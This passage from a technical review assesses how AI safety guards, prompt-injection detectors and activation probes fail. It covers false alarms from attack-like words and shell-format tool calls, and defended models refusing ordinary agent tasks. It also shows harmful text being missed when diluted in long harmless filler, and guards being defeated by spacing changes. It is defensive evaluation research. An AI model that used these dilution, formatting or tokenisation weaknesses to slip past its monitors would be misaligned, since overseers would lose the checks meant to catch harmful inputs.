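| Llama 3 with StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama 3 with SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% |
| Mistral, no defence | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Mistral with StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% |
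| Mistral with SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% |

A user's second question is a hard negative for these prompt-injection defences, because an injection is also a second task. A defence should refuse a second task that comes from a retrieved web page, but not one that comes from the user. The undefended models answered nearly all the second questions, so the defended models' refusals came from the defence training. When a prompt contained five questions, a StruQ-trained Mistral model was less likely to answer each question than the one before it.

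The wording test used 113 harmless prompts that each contain three words typical of attacks. Five detectors flagged many more of these than of ordinary harmless prompts. But the two sets contain different prompts, so the words may not be the only cause. A better test removes the words and leaves the rest of the prompt unchanged. The prompts are harmless with or without these words, so deleting the words can't remove evidence of harm.

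| Detector | Ordinary harmless prompts flagged | Prompts with attack words flagged | Same prompts without the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| Lakera Guard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| FMOPS | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

The attack words account for 30 points of ProtectAI's false positive rate but only about 11 of Lakera Guard's. Without them, Lakera Guard still flagged nearly half of the prompts. Prompt Guard 2 had the lowest rates, but the words caused about 11 of every 13 false alarms it raised on these prompts. Deepset flagged nearly all the prompts with or without them. According to the paper's text, a single attack word raises false refusals by 40 to 50 points across fine-tuned models and detectors. In the paper's results, however, only ProtectAI and Lakera Guard show a rise that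 large, and each prompt contains three such words.

Delimiters, the markers that separate instructions from data, are another likely cue. Many known attacks imitate them, so delimiters are common in the attack examples. The paper lists them among the patterns a defence could learn but doesn't vary them separately, so their effect is unknown.

In *The Autonomy Tax*, Li and Zhao (2026) tested models defended with StruQ and SecAlign on 61 harmless technical texts that use security vocabulary. The defended models refused between 25% and 71% of the texts, while the undefended versions refused none. Li and Zhao report a refusal rate of only 0.2% for Meta SecAlign, a related defence, but that figure must come from a larger sample, since one refusal in 61 is 1.6%.

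The test included no version of these texts without the security vocabulary, so it can't show that the words caused the refusals. In the same paper, models trained with SecAlign also refused 46% to 47% of ordinary agent tasks at the first step, before they had received any outside text that could contain an attack. Some of the refusals on technical texts may therefore reflect a general tendency to refuse.

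### JSON, code and markup

Few controlled tests isolate the effect of markup, code blocks or JSON in the prompts and responses that guard models usually check. The closest evidence comes from guards that check an AI agent's calls to tools such as a calendar or payment system. An agent can write the same call as a JSON record, a line of Python or a shell command.

In *ToolRosetta*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) used a program to rewrite 1,938 such calls without changing the user's request, the history or the effect of the call. The program then converted each Python or shell version back and checked that the result matched the original. The table shows false positive rates on tasks from AgentDojo. The first five guards are specialised models, and the last two are general-purpose language models given instructions for judging tool calls.

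| Guard | False positive rate, JSON | Change with shell commands (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Safiron | 16% | +47.1 |
| AgentDoG | 63% | +29.8 |
| ShieldAgent | 40% | +26.8 |
| TS-Guard | 8% | +21.2 |
| StepGuard | 4% | +0.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8% | +2.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0.0 |

TS-Guard shows the clearest evidence of a format cue. It performed well on JSON, the format of its training data, but wrongly blocked 29% of harmless calls written as shell commands. The results for Safiron, AgentDoG and ShieldAgent are harder to interpret, because their developers built them to judge whole plans or sequences of actions and they did poorly even on the original calls. Python caused smaller shifts than shell commands, and ordinary prose had little effect on the guards that could accept it.

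StepGuard was also trained on JSON, but the change of format hardly affected it. Its training data includes different actions in the same context, which may have taught it to focus on the action itself. Demirkiran and Ernstberger don't draw that conclusion, because five guards are too few to identify the cause. They also tested a short parser that converts the call back to its original form before the guard checks it. This removes the effect for their rewritten calls, but it can't for arbitrary code, which may have no equivalent JSON record.

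A format can be associated with a verdict without affecting it. In *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 blocked 74% of harmless agent steps that contained a certain marker and 0.4% of those that didn't. The two groups also differed in their requests, histories and risks, any of which could have caused the gap. The researchers therefore edited the cues within individual steps. These edits substantially changed Haiku's blocking rate, and the effect was distinct from that of a formatting change alone.

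Format also affects how detectors classify tool outputs. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, found that the detector ProtectAI v2 wrongly flagged 0.5% of ordinary web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 30% and 67% of harmless tool outputs from two agent benchmarks. Another detector, PIGuard, gave the maximum score to a message confirming a password change. These texts differ in content as well as format, so Liu also tested the effect of removing markup. Removing HTML tags cut PIGuard's false positive rate from 24.6% to 5.6%, and removing field names from records in YAML, a data format, cut it from 20.0% to 6.7%. Field names can carry some meaning, so the HTML result is better evidence that formatting alone can cause false alarms.

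Some classifiers do not depend on formatting markers. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) describes a probe that checks whether an agent has cheated on its task. The probe's input contains tags that separate commands from their results. Removing, shuffling or replacing these tags lowered the AUC by at most 0.005, from a baseline of 0.947. But AUC would not change if all the scores shifted equally.

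### Spacing and tokens

Demirkiran and Ernstberger also added blank space at the end of each call to control for changes in tokenisation, the way a model splits text into tokens. On AgentDojo tasks, this changed 3.4% of TS-Guard's verdicts and at most 4.1% for any guard in the main comparison. Some of those changes are probably random, because the guards run on outside services can give different answers to the same input.

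Spacing inside words can have a larger effect because it changes how the words are split into tokens. The OECD's *Meta's AI Safety Model Vulnerability Exposed* (2024) reports that changes to spacing and punctuation could defeat Prompt-Guard-86M, Meta's earlier detector for jailbreaks and prompt injections. Meta modified the tokeniser for Llama Prompt Guard 2 to resist inserted whitespace and fragmented words, according to hipocap's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 Model Card*, a copy of Meta's description.

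The card reports that recall at a 1% false positive rate rose from 21.2% with the earlier detector to 97.5% with the larger new model. Meta attributes that gain to a new loss function, which penalises overconfident scores on harmless prompts. The card doesn't explain how the new tokeniser works or report a test of it alone.

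## How much does surrounding harmless text hide harmful text?

Chen and colleagues tested 13 guard models and found that, on average, they caught about three-quarters of harmful samples in inputs of 256 words but only a quarter in inputs of 32,768 words, where nearly everything else was harmless.

### How the test inputs are built

Chen and colleagues took short samples labelled harmful or harmless from 17 public safety benchmarks. Some samples were prompts, and others were responses together with the user's query. They padded each sample with neutral text to one of eight total lengths, doubling from 256 to 32,768 words, and placed it at the start, at the end or at one of three points in between. They counted a guard as correct if its verdict on the whole input matched the sample's original label.

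For example, a 60-word harmful request in the middle of a 256-word input has 98 words of filler on each side and makes up 23% of the input. In the middle of a 32,768-word input, the same request has 16,354 words of filler on each side and makes up 0.18% of the input.

The filler comes from 500,000 English Wikipedia articles, cut into passages of up to 2,048 characters. The researchers ran several guard models on every passage, both as a prompt and as a response, and discarded any passage that at least one model flagged. Each sample appears once with randomly chosen passages and once with passages on a related topic. This gives 30,400 inputs, of which 17,600 contain a harmful sample.

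The control set, in which copies of a harmful sample fill the whole input, has 8,800 inputs of the same eight lengths.

### Separating dilution from length

| Input | Recall at 256 words | Recall at 32,768 words | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful sample in harmless filler | 76.0% | 25.1% | −50.9 |
| Harmful sample repeated | 85.4% | 67.5% | −17.9 |

The repeated samples involve no dilution, so their 17.9-point fall estimates the effect of length alone. The padded samples lost another 33 points. If the two effects add up, dilution explains about two-thirds of the loss and length about one-third. Chen and colleagues suggest that the length effect comes from context-window limits and positions beyond those the models can handle well. Both explanations are plausible at the longest setting, since 32,768 words is roughly 44,000 tokens.

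The split is only approximate. If the repetition itself makes the control inputs look suspicious, length does more damage than they suggest.

Chen and colleagues also grouped the padded inputs by how much of each input was harmful. When the harmful sample made up at least half of the input, the guards caught 73.7% of harmful prompts and 83.5% of harmful responses. When it made up less than 0.5%, they caught 31.7% of the prompts and 33.6% of the responses. The lowest shares occurred in the longest inputs, so these figures also include the effect of length.

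### Differences between guards

The averages conceal very large differences. These are some of the results with harmless filler:

| Guard model | Recall, 256 words | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16,384 | 32,768 | False positive rate, 256 → 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 83.7% | 81.6% | 81.3% | 78.6% | 68.9% | 18.9% → 20.1% |
| PolyGuard 7B | 91.9% | 89.2% | 87.0% | 74.4% | 50.3% | 32.8% → 22.2% |
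| Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B, strict | 87.9% | 84.6% | 80.0% | 62.8% | 33.5% | 15.3% → 4.8% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B, loose | 56.5% | 44.5% | 39.3% | 31.1% | 10.3% | 3.6% → 1.1% |
| NemotronGuard V2 8B | 64.4% | 47.3% | 17.1% | 21.7% | 25.1% | 7.9% → 15.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 66.1% | 37.7% | 25.9% | 15.7% | 14.5% | 7.9% → 1.8% |
| WildGuard 7B | 86.4% | 76.3% | 13.7% | 2.3% | 0.1% | 16.3% → 43.1% |

WildGuard and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard start less than three points apart, but at 4,096 words gpt-oss-safeguard still catches 81% of the harmful samples and WildGuard only 14%. The study doesn't show why. gpt-oss-safeguard is the largest model tested and reasons before it answers, but reasoning alone can't explain the gap. GuardReasoner, which also writes out its reasoning, falls from 88.4% to 44.5%, and a reasoning model from the Nemotron family falls from 77.2% to 14.6%.

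The full results have 15 rows for 13 models because two versions of Qwen3Guard each appear twice, once in a strict setting and once in a loose one. Qwen3Guard can label a text "controversial", which the strict setting counts as harmful and the loose setting counts as harmless. The averages of 76.0% and 25.1% match the 13 models with Qwen3Guard in its strict setting. Across all 15 rows, average recall falls from 73.1% to 23.0%.

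Some of the misses were unreadable answers rather than wrong verdicts. At 32,768 words, four guards gave unreadable answers to between 6.5% and 39.7% of the inputs, and Chen and colleagues counted every such answer as an error. WildGuard had the highest rate, which explains part of its near-zero recall and probably most of the rise in its false positive rate. A system that flagged an input whenever its guard gave an unreadable answer would catch some of these harmful samples but raise more false alarms.

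In the other 11 rows, the false positive rate fell along with recall. Llama Guard 3, for example, flagged fewer inputs, both harmful and harmless, as they got longer. Part of its lost recall therefore seems to come from a general drop in scores, and a lower threshold for long inputs might recover some of it.

Chen and colleagues describe the decline as monotonic, which is true of the average but not of every guard. NemotronGuard V2 did worst at 4,096 words and then partly recovered. NemotronGuard V3 and Llama Guard 4 also improved slightly between the last two lengths in the table.

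The guards also did better when the harmful sample was at either end of the input than when it was further in. For prompts, this gap grew from 6.7 points at 256 words to 30.9 points at 16,384 words. For responses, it grew from almost nothing to 17.9 points, and the start was the best position at every length.

### From attention to verdict

To find out how filler changes a verdict, Chen and colleagues examined the internal computations of six of the guards. These guards read the whole input and then compute a score, called a logit, for each possible next word of their answer. Each earlier token's contribution to that computation depends on its attention weight. The weights add up to 1, and each is proportional to the exponential of the token's raw attention score, so none can be zero and every added token slightly reduces the weight left for the others.

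Suppose a harmful request has 100 tokens, and the guard gives each of them 50 times as much weight as a token of filler (the numbers are invented). With 200 tokens of filler, the request gets

100 × 50 / (100 × 50 + 200) = 96%

of the attention. With 20,000 tokens of filler, it gets 5,000 / 25,000, or 20%. The guard still strongly favours the harmful tokens, but there are now so many others that they take most of the total.

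In the six guards, attention on the harmful sample fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1 as the input grew from 256 to 32,768 words. A fixed sample's share of the input falls by a factor of 128 over the same range, so the guards compensate for much but not all of the dilution.

The next step is the margin between the two possible verdicts:

margin = logit(unsafe) − logit(safe)

The guard flags the input if the margin is positive. With more filler, the margins on harmful inputs shrank in all six guards. For several guards, many of these margins fell below zero, so the guards missed harmful inputs they had correctly flagged before. With repeated samples, attention on the harmful text rose, and most guards' margins stayed the same or increased slightly. The length effect in the overall averages may therefore come mostly from guards outside this group of six.

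Chen and colleagues also checked whether attention, margin and recall are correlated after controlling for length. Across 48 combinations of guard and length, the partial correlation was 0.65 between attention and margin, 0.83 between margin and recall, and 0.56 between attention and recall. The correlation between margin and recall is weak evidence, because the sign of the margin decides the verdict. The correlation between attention and margin is more informative, but the 48 points come from only six guards, and differences between the guards could explain part of it. Chen and colleagues call the result consistent with a causal chain, not proof of one.

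### Interventions on what the guard can see

A stronger test is to change what the guard attends to. Using harmful inputs of 8,192 to 32,768 words, the researchers hid parts of the input from the six guards:

| What the guard could see | Inputs flagged |
|---|---|
| Only the harmful sample | 70.2% |
| The full input | 47.8% |
| Only filler, in the same amount as the harmful sample | 24.0% |

Hiding the filler raised the guards' recall by 22 points, so they could detect many of the samples they had missed. The filler-only condition shows that shorter input alone doesn't explain this gain.

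In that condition, with nothing harmful visible, the guards still flagged 24% of these inputs. Some of the flags on the full inputs may therefore have been unrelated to the harmful sample. However, hiding most of a text from a guard is unnatural and could itself cause false alarms.

This experiment supports dilution in a broad sense, but it doesn't show that the dilution happens through attention. Removing the filler would also help if the guard had been treating encyclopaedia-like prose or length as a sign of harmlessness.

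A language model has many attention heads, each with its own set of weights. In the guard models, the top 5% of heads accounted for between 28% and 52% of all attention on the harmful text. Mostly the same heads stood out in the base models, so training the models as guards seems to have strengthened these heads rather than created new ones.

The researchers selected the 5% of heads that most consistently attended to harmful text over filler, then multiplied those heads' attention to the harmful text by 2, 4 and 8. This raised recall by 1.5, 3.8 and 6.4 points, while the same change to randomly chosen heads slightly lowered it, so attention in the selected heads does affect the verdict. But even the largest change recovered less than a third of the recall that hiding the filler recovered. The rest could depend on other heads, on earlier stages of processing or on information the guard takes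 from the filler itself. The researchers did not test whether guards start to miss harmful text in short inputs when attention to it is reduced.

### Chunked detection and attention sharpening

Chen and colleagues tested two remedies that need no retraining. One of them, chunked detection, splits the input into pieces of 64 to 512 words, runs the guard on each piece and flags the input if the guard flags any piece. A 60-word request that is 0.18% of a long document becomes nearly half of a 128-word piece, as long as the request isn't split between pieces.

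Attention sharpening keeps the input whole. It divides the raw attention scores in a small set of heads by a number below 1, which increases the differences between scores. In the invented example above, dividing by 0.5 squares the ratio of the attention on each harmful token to the attention on each harmless one, from 50 to 2,500. The harmful request's share of the attention in that head rises from 20% to 93%. The method works without locating the harmful text because it amplifies the extra attention the head already gives to harmful tokens.

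In both cases, a lookup table chooses the settings according to the length of the input and whether it is a prompt or a response. If the guard already flags the whole input, the flag stands. These are the averages for six guards:

| Test | Measure | Original guard | Chunked detection | Attention sharpening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samples in Wikipedia filler | F1 | 64.9% | 82.0% | 76.4% |
| Many-shot jailbreaks | Recall | 73.6% | 100.0% | 79.8% |
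| Harmful requests in generated harmless text | Recall | 65.0% | 81.3% | 75.2% |
| Long responses, Qwen3Guard test | F1 | 51.8% | 78.5% | 71.4% |
| Long responses, ReasoningShield test | F1 | 53.6% | 76.0% | 68.8% |

Chunked detection raised scores by an average of 21.8 points and sharpening by 12.6, but the gains varied greatly between guards. Chunked detection improved the two NemotronGuard models by 40 points each but did not improve PolyGuard, which had already scored at least 75% on each of the five tests. The lookup table adds only a little. Chunked detection averaged 83.6% over the five tests with the table and 82.2% with one fixed setting, compared with 61.8% for the original guards.

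Chunked detection raised the false positive rate on samples in Wikipedia filler from 16.9% to 29.4%, because every piece is another chance for a false alarm. Sharpening raised it to 21.9%. F1 obscures much of this increase because 58% of the test inputs are harmful. On a million harmless inputs of this kind, chunked detection would produce about 125,000 more false alarms. The false positive rate also depended heavily on piece size. At the longest length, it was 75.5% with 64-word pieces and 34.9% with 512-word pieces.

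The two tests on jailbreaks and generated text contain only harmful inputs, so they can't detect over-flagging at all.

Some of the improvement also comes from repairing unreadable answers. Sharpening lowered the false positive rate on both sets of long responses, even though neither remedy can remove a flag from an input that the guard has already flagged. This is probably because sharpening replaced unreadable answers, which had counted as false alarms, with valid verdicts. The guard YuFeng-XGuard at first caught only 10.6% of the many-shot jailbreaks because 88% of its answers were unreadable, and chunked detection raised its detection rate to 100%.

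Both remedies also need extra computation. At the longest length, chunked detection processes 2.9 times as many tokens as a single check, and sharpening processes 1.8 times as many. Chunked detection works with a guard that a developer can only call as a service, but sharpening requires access to the model's internal computations.

### Language models that list harmful sentences

In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) varied the harmful share while holding length fixed, which Chen and colleagues did not do. They used three general-purpose open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They mixed harmful and harmless sentences from collections of hate speech, offensive language and toxic comments, numbered them, and asked the model to list the numbers of the harmful ones. Harmful sentences made up 5%, 10%, 25% or 50% of each prompt,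 and prompts ran from 600 to 6,000 tokens, or up to 30,000 for two of the models. Each setting had 128 random mixtures.

At a fixed length, recall rose with the harmful share. This supports dilution, because differences in length can't explain the result. At a fixed share, recall fell as the prompts got longer, so length seems to matter too.

In another experiment, Ghorbanpour and Fraser kept the number of harmful sentences constant and added harmless ones, up to 200 sentences in total. Recall fell again. This set-up resembles the padded inputs in the guard-model study, but it does not control for length.

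In their best-known result, macro-F1 (the average of the F1 for harmful sentences and the F1 for harmless ones) was highest when about 25% of the prompt was harmful. Above that level, recall and precision for harmful sentences both kept rising, but macro-F1 fell because the models wrongly listed more of the harmless sentences as harmful. Precision tends to rise with the harmful share anyway, because there are fewer harmless sentences to list by mistake.

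In long prompts, the models listed about the right fraction of sentences as harmful, but often included harmless ones. When they judged sentences one at a time, they flagged far too many. Llama 3, for instance, flagged 71% of the sentences in a hate-speech dataset where only 38% were hateful.

Harmful sentences near the beginning were generally the easiest to find, and those near the end were the hardest. The guards in the other study did relatively well at the end of a prompt, at least up to 16,384 words. These results don't really conflict, because the tasks are so different. The models in this study had to find every harmful sentence, while a guard needs only enough evidence for one verdict and can correctly flag a document after detecting just one harmful sentence out of ten.

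### A guard trained on long inputs

A developer can also include long inputs in a guard's training data. *AprielGuard* (Kasundra, Praharaj and colleagues, 2025) describes a guard with 8 billion parameters from the software company ServiceNow, trained on inputs of up to 32,000 tokens. The researchers tested it on 282 texts, including incident reports, conversations and material retrieved by a search system. Each had between 8,000 and 32,000 tokens, and more than half had under 16,000. The researchers inserted harmful content or attacks at different points in harmless texts, for example in a comment thread or a metadata field, while trying to keep the whole text coherent.

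| Task | Mode | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | Verdict only | 96% | 1% |
| Harmful content | With written reasoning | 78% | 0% |
| Jailbreaks and injections | Verdict only | 98% | 11% |
| Jailbreaks and injections | With written reasoning | 94% | 10% |

These results are much better than those of most guards in Wikipedia filler, but the two tests are not comparable. Kasundra and colleagues don't report the harmful share of their texts or other guards' results on them. They also didn't test the inserted content by itself, so the effect of the surrounding text is unknown. AprielGuard's recall for harmful content was higher on these long texts than on ordinary public benchmarks (89%). Long inputs are unlikely to make detection easier, so the inserted content was probably more obvious than the benchmark content, or more like the training data.

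The results suggest that a guard can perform well on some long documents without splitting them. They don't show that training on long inputs is the reason, because no version of AprielGuard was trained only on short ones. The drop from 96% to 78% with written reasoning is another sign that reasoning doesn't necessarily keep a guard from missing harmful text in long inputs.

### Wikipedia filler and real documents

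Chen and colleagues repeated their test with three other kinds of filler, using 800 samples and six guards:

| Filler | Recall, 256 words | Recall, 32,768 words | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real chatbot conversations | 68.7% | 27.3% | −41.3 |
| Program code | 83.7% | 49.0% | −34.7 |
| Chinese Wikipedia | 71.7% | 38.7% | −33.0 |

Recall fell substantially in all three, so the effect isn't limited to English encyclopaedia articles. The differences between the fillers are less certain, because each figure is based on only about 50 harmful samples if the 800 samples are spread evenly.

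In the main test, filler on a related topic hid harmful text slightly less well than random filler, by 1.7 to 4.5 points. Chen and colleagues suggest that a related topic keeps the guard sensitive to risk. Such filler might instead make a guard more likely to flag anything, including harmless samples, and the comparison can't rule this out because it covers only recall. Topic can't fully explain how well filler hides harmful text, since code has little in common with most harmful requests yet hid them less well than conversations did.

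Whether filler reads as a real document can matter more than its length. *Confidently Wrong* placed injected instructions with harmless wording inside filler of up to 600 characters and measured the scores of the injection detector ProtectAI v2. At 600 characters, the average score was 0.007 in a coherent harmless document and 0.600 in neutral padding, so two fillers of the same length can push a score in opposite directions. Prompt Guard 2 scored the instructions near zero in both, which left no detection for the filler to reduce. The test is limited because the texts are very short and a harmlessly worded instruction is harder to recognise than a harmful request.

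Each Wikipedia passage is coherent, but a long input joins passages from many articles and inserts a harmful sample among them. In a real document, the harmful part is often related to the surrounding text, which could make the harm harder to notice or could provide context that confirms it. Context can also change the correct label. For example, a threat quoted in a court report is not a threat by the report's author. The padded test doesn't account for this, because it always keeps the sample's original label.

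The filtering also makes the filler unusually clean. Real documents contain news of violence, medical details and angry emails, which guards sometimes flag by mistake. The false positive rates for chunked detection were measured on filler that several guards had already classified as harmless, so the rates could well be higher on ordinary documents.

The type of document also seems to matter for prompt injection. In *LongPIBench*, the detector PIShield raised no false alarms on generated papers, résumés, emails or code reviews. It missed 13% of the injections in code reviews, 34% in papers and 85% in email threads. These documents differ in length, layout and the wording of the injection, so the results don't show which difference matters. The benchmark's real documents produced the same general pattern of failures as the generated ones.

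A paired design can remove some of these differences. *MINE* (2026) describes a benchmark made by expanding 694 short passages into contexts averaging 4,032 words, so each injection test has a short and a long version based on the same passage. This keeps the surrounding text on topic, but length and dilution still change together, as they do in the Wikipedia test when its repeated control is left out.

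Many long harmful prompts aren't padded. Ronchetti (2026), in *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, examined naturally long prompts from the Aegis2 safety dataset and found signs of harm throughout. A detector based on text embeddings separated harmful from harmless prompts about equally well using the first, middle or last 256 tokens, with AUCs between 0.81 and 0.88. A second detector, which compared a language model's activations on each prompt with those on short labelled examples, still did much worse on long prompts than on short ones. Using long examples recovered most of the loss.

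Many-shot jailbreaks contain harmful demonstrations throughout. In the study by Chen and colleagues, the six guards' average recall fell from 93% on the shortest of these prompts to 39% on the longest. Harmless filler can't explain that drop, though unreadable answers explain part of it.

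## How does the rule for combining scores affect padding?

A probe can score every token of an input, and a guard model can score a document piece by piece. A pooling rule combines these scores into a single verdict on the whole input. Chunked detection, for example, flags an input if the guard model flags any piece. Pooling rules differ mainly in how much weight they give a short harmful passage in a long input.

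### The main rules

Suppose an input has *n* tokens and a probe gives token *j* a score *s*(*j*), which is positive if the token looks harmful. Mean pooling averages the scores:

mean score = [*s*(1) + … + *s*(*n*)] / *n*

Maximum pooling keeps only the highest one:

maximum score = largest *s*(*j*)

In attention-weighted pooling, the probe computes a second number, *a*(*j*), for each token, and learns during training to make it larger for tokens that matter more:

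attention-weighted score = [sum of exp(*a*(*j*)) · *s*(*j*)] / [sum of exp(*a*(*j*))]

Rolling-window pooling averages the scores in every run of *w* neighbouring tokens and keeps the highest average:

rolling-window score = largest value, over all positions *t*, of [*s*(*t* − *w* + 1) + … + *s*(*t*)] / *w*

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) introduced rolling windows to probes, although text classifiers had long used similar rules. Some probes use only the last token's score and rely on the language model to carry the relevant information to that token.

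In this invented example, a harmful request has 20 tokens that score +8 each, and the padding consists of harmless tokens that score −2 each. The request contributes +160 to the total, so 80 harmless tokens bring the mean to zero. For the attention column, we assume that each harmful token gets 50 times the weight of a harmless one.

| Harmless tokens added | Mean | Attention-weighted | Maximum | Rolling window of 10 |
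|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 80 | 0.0 | 7.3 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 980 | −1.8 | 3.1 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 4,000 | −2.0 | 0.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 99,980 | −2.0 | −1.9 | 8.0 | 8.0 |

Suppose an input contains 20 harmful tokens that score +8 each, and every harmless token scores −2. The mean score is 10*h* − 2, where *h* is the harmful share of the input, so it turns negative when *h* falls below one fifth. Attention-weighted pooling only delays this. If each harmful token gets *k* times the weight of a harmless one, the score reaches zero after 80*k* harmless tokens instead of 80. The maximum stays at +8 however long the input gets, and so does the rolling-window score as long as the harmful tokens stay together.

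A score for every token also helps people check a verdict. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) turns such scores into heat maps of a text, and a reviewer could use these maps to find the words that triggered an alarm.

### Why the maximum raises more false alarms

As with chunked detection, a long harmless input gives the maximum more chances to go wrong. Suppose each window of a harmless document has a 0.1% chance of causing a false alarm, independently of the others. The chance of at least one false alarm in 1,000 windows is

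1 − (1 − 0.001)^1000 = 63%

To reduce the share of documents with a false alarm to 1%, the developer would have to lower the false-alarm rate per window to about one in 100,000. A higher threshold can do that, but it also misses more harmful windows. In practice, windows from the same document are not independent. A medical paper may cause dozens of false alarms and a recipe none. Fewer than 63% of documents would therefore have a false alarm, but the same kinds of document would have them repeatedly.

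Averaging within a window helps because it smooths out isolated high scores. Suppose the scores of harmless tokens vary independently around −2, with a bell-shaped distribution and a standard deviation of 2. The highest of 1,000 such scores is about +4.5 on average. The highest of a million is about +7.7, nearly as high as the +8 of a token in the harmful request. Averages of 10 tokens have a standard deviation of only about 0.6, so the highest of a million of them is about +1. A threshold can then be set well above the harmless text and well below the request. Neighbouring tokens in real text tend to have similar scores, so averaging reduces the variation less than in this example.

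### Gemini probes on inputs of a million tokens

Kramár and colleagues compared these rules on very long inputs. Their probes use the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, which is difficult because security staff and ordinary programmers ask similar questions.

The researchers trained most of the probes on about 3,200 examples, all of them short. They also set each probe's threshold on short inputs, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. The long test inputs combined a request with the code of several public repositories, and the harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens. Attacks in the short test set had fewer than 10,000 tokens. If the requests in the long attacks were about as long, harmful text made up at most about 1% of those inputs.

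| Probe | Long attacks missed | Long harmless inputs flagged | Short attacks missed | Short harmless inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 99.13% | 0.5% | 13.69% | 1.05% |
| Attention-weighted | 87.88% | 0.0% | 9.98% | 0.3% |
| Linear, maximum of a moving average | 1.73% | 13.55% | 11.37% | 1.01% |
| Attention-weighted in training, maximum in use | 0.0% | 43.97% | 8.35% | 1.88% |
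| Maximum in training and use | 0.4% | 7.76% | 15.31% | 0.3% |
| Maximum in training and use, 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.14% | 9.51% | 1.12% |
| Rolling windows with attention (the selected probe) | 3.03% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 0.7% |
| Attention-weighted, trained on long inputs | 1.34% | 1.17% | 9.40% | 0.6% |

The probes' results on short inputs barely predict their results on long ones. Every probe in the table missed between 8% and 16% of the short attacks and flagged less than 2% of the short harmless inputs. On long inputs, miss rates ranged from 0% to 99% and false positive rates from 0% to 82%. A developer who tested only on short inputs might well have chosen the attention-weighted probe, which missed seven out of eight long attacks.

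The ordinary attention-weighted probe flagged none of the long harmless inputs, but its miss rate was 87.88%. This contradicts the claim in the paper's text that attention-weighted probes flag too many long inputs. False alarms became common only when the researchers trained a probe with attention weights and then switched to the maximum score for testing. That switch reduced the miss rate to zero and raised the false positive rate from zero to 43.97%. This is the cleanest comparison in the study because the two probes differ mainly in how they combine scores at test time.

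Training with the maximum from the start reduced false alarms to 7.76%, probably because the probe had learned to avoid isolated high scores on harmless text. The version with 20 heads did much worse. Each head scores the tokens separately, and the probe adds up the heads' highest scores:

score = sum over heads of [largest score that the head gives any token]

The heads' highest scores can come from unrelated places in the input, so a long codebase could get a high total without containing any suspicious passage. More heads create more chances for this to happen. Some of the gap between 7.76% and 82.14% may also be luck, because several of the probes that used the maximum at test time varied widely between training runs.

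The selected probe combines two of the rules. It takes an attention-weighted average within each window of 10 tokens and keeps the highest of these averages. Harmless text can therefore dilute a harmful request's score only within the same window, and a single high-scoring token has less influence than it would under a plain maximum. The moving-average probe smooths less, because each new average is half the current token's score and half the previous average, so the last two or three tokens largely determine it. It flagged 13.55% of the long harmless inputs, about 11 times as many as the selected probe. But it is also a simpler, linear probe, so the difference in smoothing may not fully explain the gap.

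Small differences in the table mean little because they come from only a few inputs. Most of the miss rates on long attacks match whole numbers of misses out of 231, which suggests that the test contained 231 long attacks and that the selected probe missed seven. It also flagged ten of the 812 long harmless inputs. On these counts, a variant that used the same rolling-window training but took the maximum at test time missed four attacks (1.73%) and flagged 15 harmless inputs (1.85%). Kramár and colleagues found no significant difference in overall error between the two probes and chose the one with the more consistent results.

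A single overall error rate would have hidden the attention-weighted probe's failure on long inputs. That probe missed 87.88% of the long attacks, while the probe that used the maximum throughout missed only 0.4%. Yet the attention-weighted probe had the lower overall test error (3.53%, compared with 5.35%), because the overall figure gives false alarms on ordinary traffic much more weight than misses. That weighting may suit a product in which attacks are rare, but a developer can't tell from the overall figure whether the probe works on long inputs.

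The advantage of the maximum seems specific to the change in length. Kramár and colleagues also tested the probes on ordinary classification tasks, such as identifying the topic of a news story, where the training and test texts came from the same source. Attention weights did slightly better than the maximum on these tasks, with a median AUC of 0.975 compared with 0.969.

They also searched for better designs with AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. It tried about 2,500 designs, starting from an attention-weighted probe. Both designs the researchers kept used something like the maximum to combine scores. The final one missed 4.76% of the long attacks and flagged 1.72% of the long harmless inputs. The tests used to guide the search included no long harmless inputs, so the low false positive rate is not simply a result of tuning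 on them.

### Training on long inputs instead

The attention-weighted probe in the last row of the table uses the same pooling rule as the one that missed 87.88% of the long attacks, but it missed 1.34% after training on long inputs. Attention weighting can therefore work on a million tokens if the probe learns to give harmless text little enough weight. In the invented example, a harmful request of 20 tokens among 900,000 harmless ones keeps a positive score only if each harmful token gets more than about 11,000 times the weight of a harmless one. Training on short inputs does little to push a probe's weights toward such an extreme ratio.

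Training on long inputs is expensive because their activations don't fit in the memory of the chips that train the probe, and the software has to keep moving data in and out. Kramár and colleagues report that this made training 22 times as expensive. The resulting probe had an overall test error of 2.38%, compared with 2.64% for the selected probe, which had trained only on short inputs. Changing the pooling rule is clearly cheaper for a developer who retrains probes often or wants to compare thousands of designs.

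Unlike the selected probe, a probe trained on long inputs doesn't have to generalise to a new length, which makes the test easier for it. It's unclear how either probe would do on very different long inputs, such as novels or legal files, since the long test inputs were all built around code.

### Cascades and deployment

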